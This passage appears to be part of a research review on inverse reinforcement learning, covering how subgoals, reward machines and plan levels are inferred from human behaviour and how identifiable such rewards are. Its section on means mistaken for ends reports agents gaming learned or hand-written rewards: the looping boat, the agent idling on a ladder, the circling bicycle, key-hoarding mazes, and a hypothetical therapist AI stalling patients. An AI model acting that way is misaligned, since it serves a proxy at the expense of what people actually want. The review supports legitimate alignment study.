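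In a second task, the robot cut along a line drawn on gauze. The five demonstrations showed only straight lines, and SWIRL divided them into two steps, positioning the tool and following the line. On a mixture of straight and curved lines, 11 of 15 attempts succeeded. SWIRL and direct imitation followed straight lines about equally well, with errors of 0.21 and 0.23 centimetres. On curves with a radius of 3 centimetres, SWIRL's error was 0.57 centimetres, compared with 3.03 for direct imitation. SWIRL's error rose to 2.44 centimetres on the tightest curves.

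The learned reward for cutting mainly penalised distance from the line, which can apply to a line of any shape. But the researchers had supplied that distance, measured by a camera, as a feature. A learner given only the tool's position could have found the same two segments but learned a reward for moving straight ahead.

### Recording the stages as an automaton

A list of subgoals in a fixed order cannot describe every task. Some tasks can be done in either of two orders, and others fail after one wrong action. An automaton can describe these cases using a set of stages, called nodes, and rules for moving between them when particular events occur. A reward machine is an automaton that also gives a reward for each move. In the kitchen, the event "food in bowl" could take the machine from its starting node to a second one, and "bowl in fridge" would then earn a reward of 1. Opening the fridge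 with the food still on the plate would earn nothing, because the machine would still be at its starting node.

*Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of memory in a simulated navigation task. An aircraft had to visit regions of four types in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, and any other order meant failure. The paper's method asked a demonstrator whether particular sequences completed the task, built an automaton from the answers, and then learned a reward that depended on both the aircraft's surroundings and the automaton's current node. In ten new environments, this method succeeded 96 per cent of the time. A learner that recorded whether each type of region had been visited succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and one with no memory 0.3 per cent.

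The ticks failed because a second visit to region 0 leaves them unchanged, so a learner cannot tell one visit from two. On an easier task, they worked almost as well as the automaton, succeeding 93 per cent of the time against 95. The memory in Krishnan and colleagues' method also consists of ticks, but its clusters include time as well as place, so it could treat the second visit as a separate subgoal. Memarian and colleagues point out that this method still assumes that a single sequence of subtasks describes the whole task.

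Memarian and colleagues told the learner which kinds of region could matter. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) set out to infer the relevant events as well as the nodes. They use the fact that a person at a given node has fixed action probabilities in each place. If a person acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. For example, a person who turns left on first entering the kitchen, but right once the bowl is full, must have moved to a different node.

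Every such pair of histories is a constraint. A program called a satisfiability solver looks for a machine and a set of event labels that meet all the constraints, and the researchers prefer the machine with the fewest nodes. This preference serves the same purpose as the prior on subgoals, since a machine could otherwise have a new node for every step. They proved that histories cannot add anything beyond a certain length, which is the number of places times the square of the largest number of nodes allowed.

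In a 4-by-4 grid, a simulated robot patrolled four rooms in order. The proved limit was 256 steps, but histories of 9 steps were enough to recover the four nodes and the layout of the rooms, apart from their names. That took 414 million pairs and about 25 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers designed a version that uses only histories on which the remaining candidate machines differ. It needed fewer than 300,000 pairs and took about half the time.

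These worlds are very small, and Shehab and colleagues assumed that they knew the exact probability of every action after every history in the range they used. With real recordings, a learner would have to estimate these probabilities and could mistake a chance difference for a new stage. Shehab and colleagues note that people may also need memory because they cannot see everything that matters. For example, someone who doesn't find the lid in the cupboard may then search elsewhere, acting differently in the same kitchen because they have learned something. The method would add a node for this, although the person is still at the same stage of the task.

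### Taking the subgoals from a description

A learner can use what somebody says about the task instead of a prior or a count of nodes. *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2023) pairs each demonstration with a short description, such as "collect wood, then craft a boat". The description gives the number and order of the subgoals, but the learner has to work out where each one ends and what the words mean.

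For each phrase, the method trains a classifier to predict whether a state satisfies it. It then searches for the best places to cut the demonstration. An action scores highly if it is close to the lowest-cost way of completing the rest of the described task, according to a Boltzmann rule with costs in place of values. A cut scores highly if the current subgoal is true at that moment and the next one is not yet true. The method uses these scores to improve the classifiers, then repeats the process.

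The cuts mark when subgoals become true, but the person may have started working towards a subgoal before the previous cut. If the task is to mine gold and then craft a boat, an efficient player may collect wood for the boat on the way to the gold. Luo and colleagues count everything up to the gold as the first segment, and their planner allows work on different subgoals to overlap in this way. A method that gave each segment a separate reward would have trouble explaining why someone looking for gold stopped to collect wood.

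In a grid world modelled on Minecraft, the learned subgoals let a planner complete 99.6 per cent of tasks of the kinds it had trained on, and 97.8 per cent of new combinations. A maximum-entropy IRL method completed 36.5 and 1.8 per cent. Part of the difference is due to other advantages of Luo and colleagues' method, which received each description as a ready-made automaton and searched for plans with an accurate model of the world. The IRL method interpreted the description with a neural network and learned its behaviour by reinforcement learning. The results show that the whole system combines subgoals well, but not how much of the gain comes from using subgoals instead of a reward.

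The demonstrations also show which subgoals tend to come before others. Given only a final goal that needed four or five subgoals, a planner that used these patterns examined 4,311 possible states to reach a 70 per cent success rate, compared with 19,220 for a planner without subgoals.

### Rewards that change over time

The reward can also depend directly on time. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) show how little behaviour then reveals. Let π(a | s, t) be the probability that a person takes action a in state s at step t. Pick any numbers ν(s, t) for the values of the states, with zero at the end. The reward

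r(s, a, t) = ln π(a | s, t) − γ·E[ν(s′, t + 1)] + ν(s, t)

explains the behaviour perfectly, if the person plans with the soft values used in maximum-entropy IRL. Setting every ν to zero leaves the logarithm of the action's own probability as its reward. On this account, the person reached left at step 12 because they like reaching left at step 12. This is the equivalent of calling every floor tile a subgoal.

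The researchers resolve the ambiguity by choosing the sequence of rewards with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the end of the record and extends one constant reward backwards for as long as it can explain the behaviour, then starts another. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes.

The test used a 5-by-5 grid over 50 steps, with a reward that changed five times. The algorithm found all five changes from 8 million demonstrations, 3.5 on average from 1 million, and only about one from 200,000. With less data, the algorithm allows for larger errors in the estimated behaviour, so a simpler reward can still fit. The number of changes it finds therefore depends partly on the amount of data. The method also assumes that every demonstrator switches at the same step, which is reasonable in a simulation but unlikely for demonstrators in a real kitchen.

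Research on animals has the same problem, since a mouse cannot report when it stopped looking for water and started exploring. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* treats the reward as a mixture of "goal maps", each of which gives a number to every place, and lets the weights on the maps vary over time. In a second set of simulations, Shehab and colleagues looked for the smallest number of maps that could explain the behaviour, and recovered the true maps for home and water more cleanly than this earlier method did. However, they gave the earlier method far fewer demonstrations because it could not handle as many.

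A reward with gradually changing weights suits an animal that slowly becomes thirsty. Other methods assume abrupt switches, and *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning For Interpretable Behavior Representation* reports that a step function described the changes in animals' intentions better than a smooth curve. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) also use switches in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. Their method is called SWIRL, for "switching IRL", but differs from the SWIRL that Krishnan's group tested on the surgical robot. It divides a long recording into short decision processes, each with its own reward, and lets behaviour depend on what the animal did before. Perception experiments provide independent evidence for this dependence, since earlier choices and rewards influence how mice behave in them.

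Ke and colleagues found that their method did better on recordings of real animals than models without this dependence on the past. Sheng and colleagues continue this line of work with a recurrent network, which has no fixed limit on how far back its memory can extend. But with real animals, researchers can check only whether a model predicts behaviour and whether its rewards look sensible. A mouse that heads for the water port may be thirsty, or it may be exploring that part of the maze.

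The check is harder still when animals move freely and there is no grid of places to assign rewards to. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes a mouse's behaviour as a changing mixture of reusable patterns, and gives a formula for converting the patterns' weights into a reward that varies over time. The formula needs the value of every possible next state, which is practical to calculate only when states and actions are discrete, so the paper examines the recovered rewards only in discrete experiments. For mice moving freely, the method gives the patterns of movement but no tested account of what the mice wanted.

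## Means mistaken for ends

A learner that has found a subgoal knows what somebody was trying to reach, but not what they wanted it for. A person who fetches a lid wants to cover the food, and wouldn't bother if the bowl already had one. A robot with a learned reward for fetching lids would go and get another. The argument behind this worry has four steps:

1. People do most things for the sake of something else.
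2. A record that is short, or that divides behaviour finely, mostly shows the means.
3. A learner that fits a reward to such a record can end up valuing the means for their own sake.
4. Nobody notices the mistake until the means stop serving the end.

### The man at the pump

In *Intention*, a philosophical study of action, Anscombe (1957) imagined a man who pumps poisoned water into a house's supply. He is moving his arm, pumping, filling the supply and poisoning the people who live there, and all four descriptions are true. Anscombe orders them by asking "Why?". He moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the supply, and fills the supply to poison the household.

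Suppose a robot takes over from the man, with a reward learned at one of these levels. If the reward is for moving the arm, the robot will keep moving it when the well is dry. If the reward is for water in the supply, the robot may use a hose instead, and it will continue after somebody has cleaned the source, even though the man would stop. All of these rewards fit the man's behavior until something like this happens.

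Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. His arm moves just as it would if he meant to poison people. She asks whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so, but a learner that has only a film of the pumping doesn't have his statement as evidence.

Anscombe argues that once somebody has said what is desirable about the thing they want, it makes no sense to keep asking what it is for. But she criticised Aristotle's proof that a person's actions have a single final end, and held that there are many kinds of good, so a learner may have several ends to find.

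### Ninety-nine dull days

Steinhardt and Evans show how easily a learner can miss a person's goal. In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it wrongly predicts that the person will take two days off, its accuracy falls to 98 per cent, and a learner choosing by accuracy would prefer the first model.

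Scoring the models by the probabilities they assign leaves the same problem. Suppose the enjoyment model gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day. Its log score for the whole record is

99·ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 ≈ −5.6

To match this, the goal model must assign a probability of about 0.946 to what the person does each day. At 0.94 it does worse, even though it correctly represents what the person wants.

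A finer description makes the goal an even smaller part of the record. If a log contains 500 movements a day for 100 days and only one of them, such as pressing "send", achieves the goal, a model that assumes the person enjoys the work is wrong about one movement in 50,000. A record of task-level choices might contain a single decision to take on the project, so there would be no dull days for the model to treat as rewarding. But this description can miss the value of the activity itself. Some people dig a garden mainly because they enjoy digging, and a robot that gave them a finished garden would take away what they wanted.

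Many records also end before the person reaches the goal. Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet companies have far more short records of many people than long records of one person, and that the long records cover only online activity. A log may show that a student read course notes most days but leave out the exam and the internship that followed.

One objection is that the details would reveal the goal. A student preparing for an exam goes back over the topics they got wrong, which someone reading for pleasure has less reason to do. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable, but they point to a case where similar reasoning failed. N-gram models, which use only the last few words, predicted the next word better than models that treat sentences as trees, in which phrases contain other phrases, even though linguistic theory describes sentences that way. Steinhardt and Evans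 suggest that the trees helped mainly in unusual sentences, which hardly affected the average score.

This analogy doesn't tell us how often a reward learner would make the same mistake. Large language models, which have since replaced n-gram models, handle complicated sentences well without built-in trees. A flexible enough predictor might likewise learn to anticipate people's goals, though a designer would still have to find those goals inside it before using them as a reward.

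When a shortcut to the goal appears, the enjoyment model wrongly predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the boring task. An assistant that used this model's reward would look for more boring tasks to give them. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, which here means those for day 100, but this requires someone to know which day matters.

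### Alice's vegetables

Sometimes the mistake follows directly from the learning method. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she prefers their taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

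The paper examines a common method of learning rewards from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Suppose each clip shows one step from the same starting state. A person who thinks ahead judges a clip by the reward of the starting state plus V, the value of the state it leads to, which includes everything they expect to happen later. The starting state is the same in both clips, so their log-odds of choosing the step to s over the step to s′ are

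V(s) − V(s′)

The method assumes that the person considered only the rewards inside the clip. It therefore explains the same log-odds as

r̂(s) − r̂(s′)

where r̂ is the learned reward. With enough comparisons that link all the states, r̂ equals V plus a constant, so the method has learned how promising each state is and treats this as how good it is to be there. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

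Methods that use Q, such as Ramachandran and Amir's, are less likely to mistake means for ends because Q already includes later rewards. They can still make this mistake if the record ends early, or if a reward for the means and a reward for the end predict the same behaviour.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

For some purposes, learning the means is enough. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two approaches. In narrow value learning, a system tries to learn a person's subgoals and instrumental aims, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. In ambitious value learning, it tries to learn what the person wants in the very long run. A system that succeeded at this could keep pursuing what the person wanted after their death, and might spend months or years on subgoals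 they would never have chosen.

The case for ambitious learning is that a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use those plans. Correcting small errors in human plans would not be enough. But people are often uncertain or inconsistent about what they want in the long run, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and Christiano doubts that there is always a single answer to learn. He thinks it is unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

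Narrow learning looks more tractable, and engineers need it for the systems they build now. Christiano argues that it could also achieve more than it first appears to, because people's instrumental aims include staying in control of their AI systems and better understanding what they want. A system that learned these aims could use all its abilities to pursue them, while leaving people to decide what they ultimately want and helping them avoid errors as they do.

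Instrumental aims can go out of date. Someone who saves dollars would stop if dollars no longer bought anything, but a system that had learned only that this person values dollars might sell their house to get more. Christiano expects narrow learners to keep collecting data and asking their users questions as circumstances change. This would work well for gradual changes, but after a sudden one the system would have to recognise that it should ask before selling the house.

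### Paying for subgoals

A machine can also make the means useless by repeating them. Marklund and colleagues recall a simulated boat race in which an agent received rewards for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the lap. The designers had written that reward by hand, but learned rewards can have the same effect. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents with rewards learned from people, and one agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, which suggests that the reward wrongly counted progress towards the key as good in itself.

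A small error in the learned reward can make an agent stay in a state it should only pass through. In Marklund and colleagues' main example, an agent waits in an ordinary state with a reward of 0, passes through an unpleasant one with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward and goes back to waiting. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full round then takes 102 steps and earns about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the unpleasant state is 5 instead of −1. By that measure, staying there earns 5 per step and completing rounds earns about 1.03, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result.

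This happens because the agent can rarely revisit the goal but can stay at the step before it. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its patients learn to resist their compulsions for a minute at first, and then for longer. If the therapist gets a reward for each short success, and patients leave once they are cured, it gets the most reward by never moving on to the longer exercises.

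Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, used potential-based shaping to reward progress safely. For a move from s to s′, it adds γ·h(s′) − h(s) to the reward. Suppose a robot can move a bowl between the table and the fridge door, and from the door into the fridge, where the task ends. Putting the bowl in the fridge earns 10, and γ is 0.9. A designer wants to encourage the robot to reach the door, and can either pay a plain bonus of 5 for each arrival or use shaping with h = 5 at the door and 0 elsewhere:

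| | Original reward | Plain bonus | Shaped bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table to door | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Door to table | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Door to fridge | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Discounted total for going straight to the fridge | 9 | 14 | 9 |
| Discounted total for going back and forth for ever | 0 | 26.3 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, the robot gets the most reward by never putting the food away. Shaping takes the bonus back whenever the robot leaves the door, so a loop gives no net reward: 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

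In a task that ends, h should be zero at the end. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can make the best policy worse in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures to bonuses of the wrong form. For example, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for getting closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination. A shaped reward would have penalized it for moving away again.

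In practice, shaping may improve reliability more than speed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared shaping with ordinary bonuses for a humanoid robot and found that shaping sped up learning only slightly but made the results depend much less on the size of the bonuses.

Shaping is also a safer way to use the values that Marklund and colleagues' learner mistakes for rewards. If V were the potential in a shaping term added to the true reward, it would guide a robot towards the goal without giving it a reason to loop. Marklund and colleagues note a related result by Knox and colleagues, who found that a learned reward equal to Q − V preserves the best policies, although agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated Q − V. Somebody still has to specify the true reward, because if the shaping terms are the only reward, every way of behaving from a given starting point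 has the same total reward.

### Keys and chests

An agent can also learn to pursue the means even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests. Each chest took one key to open. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes reversed this ratio.

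In the test mazes, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys more easily than chests because keys gave more frequent signs of progress. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) says the agent ignored chests when keys were plentiful, but Langosco and colleagues report that it still visited some.

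This experiment shows that an agent can confuse means and ends if its training never separates them. Langosco and colleagues compare this with the ambiguity of rewards in IRL. The experiment doesn't show that IRL makes the same mistake, because the researchers neither inferred a reward from behaviour nor varied the level of description.

More varied training can help. Another of their agents learned to run to the end of a level, where the coin always was, instead of to the coin itself. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that a task with keys and chests needed more variety than this. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agent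 put too much effort into keys unless at least about 10 per cent of the mazes had more keys than chests.

They also let a program choose the training mazes, favoring those where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. When the program could calculate that score exactly, its most flexible version was robust even if only one in 100,000 of the mazes it started from was key-rich. When it had to estimate the best score from the agent's past results, the same version did worse than ordinary training. The program underestimated how much better the agent could have done, because the agent rarely did well by chance in mazes with so few chests.

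All of these remedies used a correct reward for opening chests, including in the mazes with many keys. A learner that infers its reward from watching someone who never has spare keys has no such reward to correct it.

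## Whether behaviour alone can reveal the level of choice

A learner could infer the level of description along with the reward. Cundy and Filan did this on a small scale, with about 700 possible option sets for a simulated taxi driver. For the approach to work more widely, choices between options would have to reveal enough about the rewards inside them, and behaviour would have to show that the person was choosing between options.

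### What a chosen option hides

Suppose a person can leave a bowl of leftovers on the counter, which is worth 8, or choose the option of storing it. The option has two steps, carrying the bowl to the fridge door and putting it inside. With a discount of 0.9 per step, these three reward functions all give the option the same value:

| Reward function | Carrying the bowl to the door | Putting it inside | Discounted total |
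|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 18 | −10 | 9 |

With β = 1, all three predict that the person stores the food 73 per cent of the time, so watching more evenings would never distinguish them. Recording every movement wouldn't help either, because the person never decided on the second step separately. The rewards within an option affect the choice between options only through their expected discounted total, so behaviour can't reveal a redistribution that leaves this total unchanged.

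It matters for a robot that chooses one step at a time. Suppose the robot can also put the bowl down at the fridge door, for a reward of 0. It then puts the food in the fridge under A, has no preference under B, and leaves the food outside under C.

B and C would be harmless shaping of A, with h set to 10 or 20 at the door, if they also subtracted h when the robot stopped there. All three robots would then finish the job. The person never stopped at the door, so their choices don't show whether the reward should include that penalty.

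Behaviour also cannot show how an option's reward is divided among its random outcomes. If the option takes the person round the left of the table half the time and round the right the other half, a reward of 2 for either side is indistinguishable from 4 for the left and nothing for the right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same shifting of reward between the uncertain outcomes of a single action and call it S′-redistribution.

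A learner can recover some of the detail when options overlap. If the person sometimes chose to carry the bowl to the door and leave it there, comparing that choice with storing the bowl would reveal the value of the second step. A learner can also assume, as Hwang and colleagues did, that practice has made the option itself nearly optimal, and then the steps inside it become evidence again.

### Any reward fits, given the right planner

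All of this assumes the learner knows that the person chose between options. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can infer if it doesn't know how the person makes decisions. They define a planner as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner sees the policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward.

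Any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy. More data can't help, since this holds even when the learner knows the policy and the environment perfectly. A robot that knows nothing else about the reward also has no safe policy to fall back on, because for every policy there is some reward under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

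Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this limit:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere;
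- a planner that takes whatever pays most immediately, with a reward of 1 for each thing the person does;
- a planner that takes whatever pays least, with a reward of −1 for each thing the person does.

Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also leaves the behaviour unchanged. A person who competently pursues what they want behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite but always does the reverse of what would achieve it, and the second description is hardly longer than the first.

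The sensible pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it contains information that the policy doesn't, such as how far each decision falls short of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, supported by psychological findings, for example that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The result also depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible pair is very short, but they argue that the absurd pairs remain simple in any reasonable language.

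### An odd taste or an ordinary habit

The same problem arises on a small scale with the driver who knows the way to work by heart. An observer can explain the two left turns with a planner that uses a familiar route and whose reward is the same for every street. A flat planner with a reward that favours one street by 1.02 fits the turns almost equally well. If the familiar-route explanation is true, the observer would need to see about 4,000 trips to expect odds of 20 to 1 in its favour.

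Even that difference disappears if the flat planner can have more tastes. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't reliably identify the habit either. Suppose a taste for a street takes 20 bits to describe and a familiar route takes 60. If the habit has distorted the driver's use of only one or two streets, tastes are the shorter explanation, though they no longer are once it has distorted four.

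A habit can make a driver's turn at a junction depend on the road they arrived by, which a taste for particular streets can't do. Suppose the route to work enters a junction from the north and turns left. The driver nearly always turns left when coming from the north, but only half the time when coming from the south. A flat planner whose reward depends only on the junction and the turn has to behave the same way in both cases. However, a researcher can still explain the difference with a flat planner by including the previous road in the state and assuming the driver prefers to turn left after arriving from the north. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allows this, because it permits a state to contain the whole history.

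One reply is that nobody needs to consider every planner and every reward. Cundy and Filan allowed at most five cells without a penalty, so their flat model couldn't explain every turn with a new preference, and the habit then explained the trips better. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that this can work, but they argue that such restrictions are "normative assumptions", which the learner can't get from the observations.

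People evidently make assumptions of this kind, since they often agree about what someone else wanted and where that person went wrong. *Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction* (Ho, Sanborn and colleagues, 2018) describes people as interpreting someone's actions by inferring the program that person was probably following. A learner could use the same assumptions, although it would also make the same mistakes as people do.

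Researchers can also study how people plan in experiments where the reward is known, at least approximately, because the researchers set the task and pay for success. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023), a model in which people weigh the value of a solution against the effort of planning it explained how they divided up tasks in a large experiment. A learner could use this as a prior and favour options that would save a person planning effort. It would still have to assume that people plan the same way in their own kitchens as in the experiment. Learning the planner from data is also difficult in practice, as Shah and colleagues found in a 2019 study discussed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

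### How much a wrong model matters

If the learner can't be sure of the planner, it helps to know how much damage a wrong one does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, write f for the learner's model and g for the way the person really turns a reward into behaviour. If the true reward is R, the learner sees the policy g(R) and finds a reward R̂ for which

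f(R̂) = g(R)

The model is robust to the error, within a tolerance ε, if R̂ is never further than ε from R. The definition also requires that the model would be this accurate if it were correct, and that it can explain every policy the person might produce. The distance runs from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

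Their earlier paper used a stricter test with no tolerance. It proves that a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational steps is certain to get the best policies right only if the real person meets two conditions in every state. The best actions must all be equally likely and more likely than any others, and every action must have some probability. The driver with the familiar route fails the first condition because they turn left at the first junction two thirds of the time, although both turns are equally good. Cundy and Filan's taxi driver, who usually drives past the landmark and comes back, also fails it.

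To apply the theorem, we have to translate the person's choices between options into probabilities for single steps. This works as long as those probabilities depend only on the current state. If they also depend on which option is under way, the state has to include the option, which the observer can't see.

Getting the full ranking of policies right is harder. The Boltzmann model guarantees this only if the person is Boltzmann-rational with the same discount and model of the world, though the learner's value of β may be wrong. The theorem therefore covers a learner that counts one choice as ten and gets only the scale of the reward wrong. It doesn't cover someone who chooses options noisily but carries them out precisely, because one value of β can't describe both.

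The 2024 paper also proves that, however close the learner's discount is to the person's, the error in the reward is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. This follows from shaping. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.99 can't detect shaping terms with h = 1,000 at the fridge door, which add 990 on arrival and subtract 1,000 at the next step. But with a discount of 0.98, the later penalty is worth only 980, so each visit to the door earns a spurious 10.

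This theorem applies directly when every action lasts equally long and the learner has only misjudged the length, but it doesn't cover options of different lengths. A similar theorem about mistakes over where actions lead would apply to a learner that knows the person's options but is wrong about where they end. None of these results compares rewards defined on different lists of actions, since both papers keep the list fixed. They also don't cover every choice set that omits or adds whole courses of action, the problem Freedman and colleagues studied.

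These are worst-case results, so one strange reward is enough to defeat a guarantee. Few people would propose a reward with bonuses of 990 and penalties of 1,000 around a fridge door. Skalse and Abate accept that considering only plausible rewards might avoid some of the problems, provided the true reward is still among them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found that a tiny error in the model, if chosen by an adversary, can cause an enormous error in the reward. But they proved that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model when the probability of the behaviour, as a function of the reward, is strongly log-concave. Roughly, this means its logarithm has a single, sharply curved peak, so a small change in the model can move the top of the peak only slightly.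 They tested these ideas in a grid world, a simulated lunar lander and with data from ten people.

This condition fails when reward can be moved between steps inside an option. Rewards A, B and C fit equally well, so the top is a level ridge, and a small error could move the estimate a long way along it. A designer could remove the ridge by allowing reward only for food in the fridge, but would then have to decide in advance which step matters. Even with a sharp peak, the bound is of little use if the model is as wrong as the flat model is about the driver's two left turns.

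Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the numerical difference between rewards, which doesn't reliably show how differently they rank policies. Doubling a reward changes its values but not its ranking of policies, and two tiny rewards can be numerically close yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also object that many rewards usually fit the behaviour equally well, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often log-concavity holds in practice.

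### People who wrote their plans down

One way to avoid the problem is to have people write down their plans. *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (Correa, Sanborn and colleagues, 2025) did this with Lightbot, a puzzle game in which a robot has to switch on every light on a grid. Participants wrote a program for the robot from five basic actions, such as walking and turning left, and could define up to four subroutines to reuse. In one puzzle, a program that listed every action needed 18 instructions. Defining a subroutine for walking three squares and switching on a light, and using it three times, reduced this to 13.

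The researchers analysed the programs of 171 people, most of whom had no programming experience. Each person had ten puzzles to solve, and the bonus was largest for the shortest program. The researchers compared several priors on programs by how well they predicted what people wrote. The scores below include a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better:

| What the prior favours | Score |
|---|---|
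| Nothing (random choice) | 43,419 |
| Short programs | 33,582 |
| Few robot actions | 31,769 |
| Short programs and few actions | 30,549 |
| Reuse of subroutines | 26,987 |
| Reuse of subroutines and few actions | 25,680 |

The number of actions predicted people's programs better than program length did, even though the bonus depended on length. Correa and colleagues suggest that participants may have found a short path first and then compressed it. *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study with the same game, had stressed compression.

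Neither preference explained why people liked to reuse one subroutine many times, sometimes even when this made the program longer. The reuse prior applies the Chinese restaurant process to subroutines, so each call to a subroutine makes another call to it more likely.

The most useful examples for inferring the level are puzzles in which different programs produced identical movements. In one puzzle, people usually wrote a single short subroutine and called it three times. Fewer people wrote another program of the same length that divided the movements among more subroutines. Somebody watching the robot couldn't tell which program was running, but could make a better guess with the reuse prior.

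It is less clear how strong this prior should be. Correa and colleagues tidied the programs before the main analysis and changed 52 per cent of them. In 28 per cent, they replaced subroutines that the program called only once with the instructions inside them. But a person may use a subroutine once to mark a subgoal. Without the tidying, the reuse model still predicted best, but its α, which sets how readily new subroutines appear, rose from 2.5 to 45. After three calls to one subroutine, the chance that the next call is to the same subroutine is 54 per cent when α is 2.5 and 6 per cent when α is 45.

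The game may also have encouraged people to think in subroutines, since the screen had spaces for them. Participants never carried out the actions, and Correa and colleagues point out that the programs may differ from the plans people use when they act. The researchers also set the goal, so the experiment is evidence about how people organise a task when an observer already knows the reward.

### Timing, speech and interruptions

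Outside the laboratory, a learner can look for evidence that a list of actions leaves out, such as pauses and remarks. These are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to them. But assumptions about when people hesitate are easier to test than assumptions about what they want.

Psychologists often infer chunks from timing. Correa and colleagues cite studies in which people responded more slowly or made more errors when they moved from one chunk to the next. If a long pause comes before 60 per cent of new options and 10 per cent of other steps, a long pause multiplies the odds that the next step starts a new option by six, and the absence of one multiplies them by 0.44. Pauses can show when somebody made a decision but not which alternatives they considered. A pause may also have another cause, such as a driver waiting for a lorry to pass.

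People can also describe their plans. In *Learning a Hierarchical Planner from Humans in Multiple Generations* (2023), users teach an agent by giving it a goal and a hint in ordinary language, and the agent builds a library of ways to break problems into smaller ones. Such descriptions give the learner named chunks. But people may choose a level of detail to suit the listener, so someone who says "I put the leftovers away" may still have decided separately which shelf to use.

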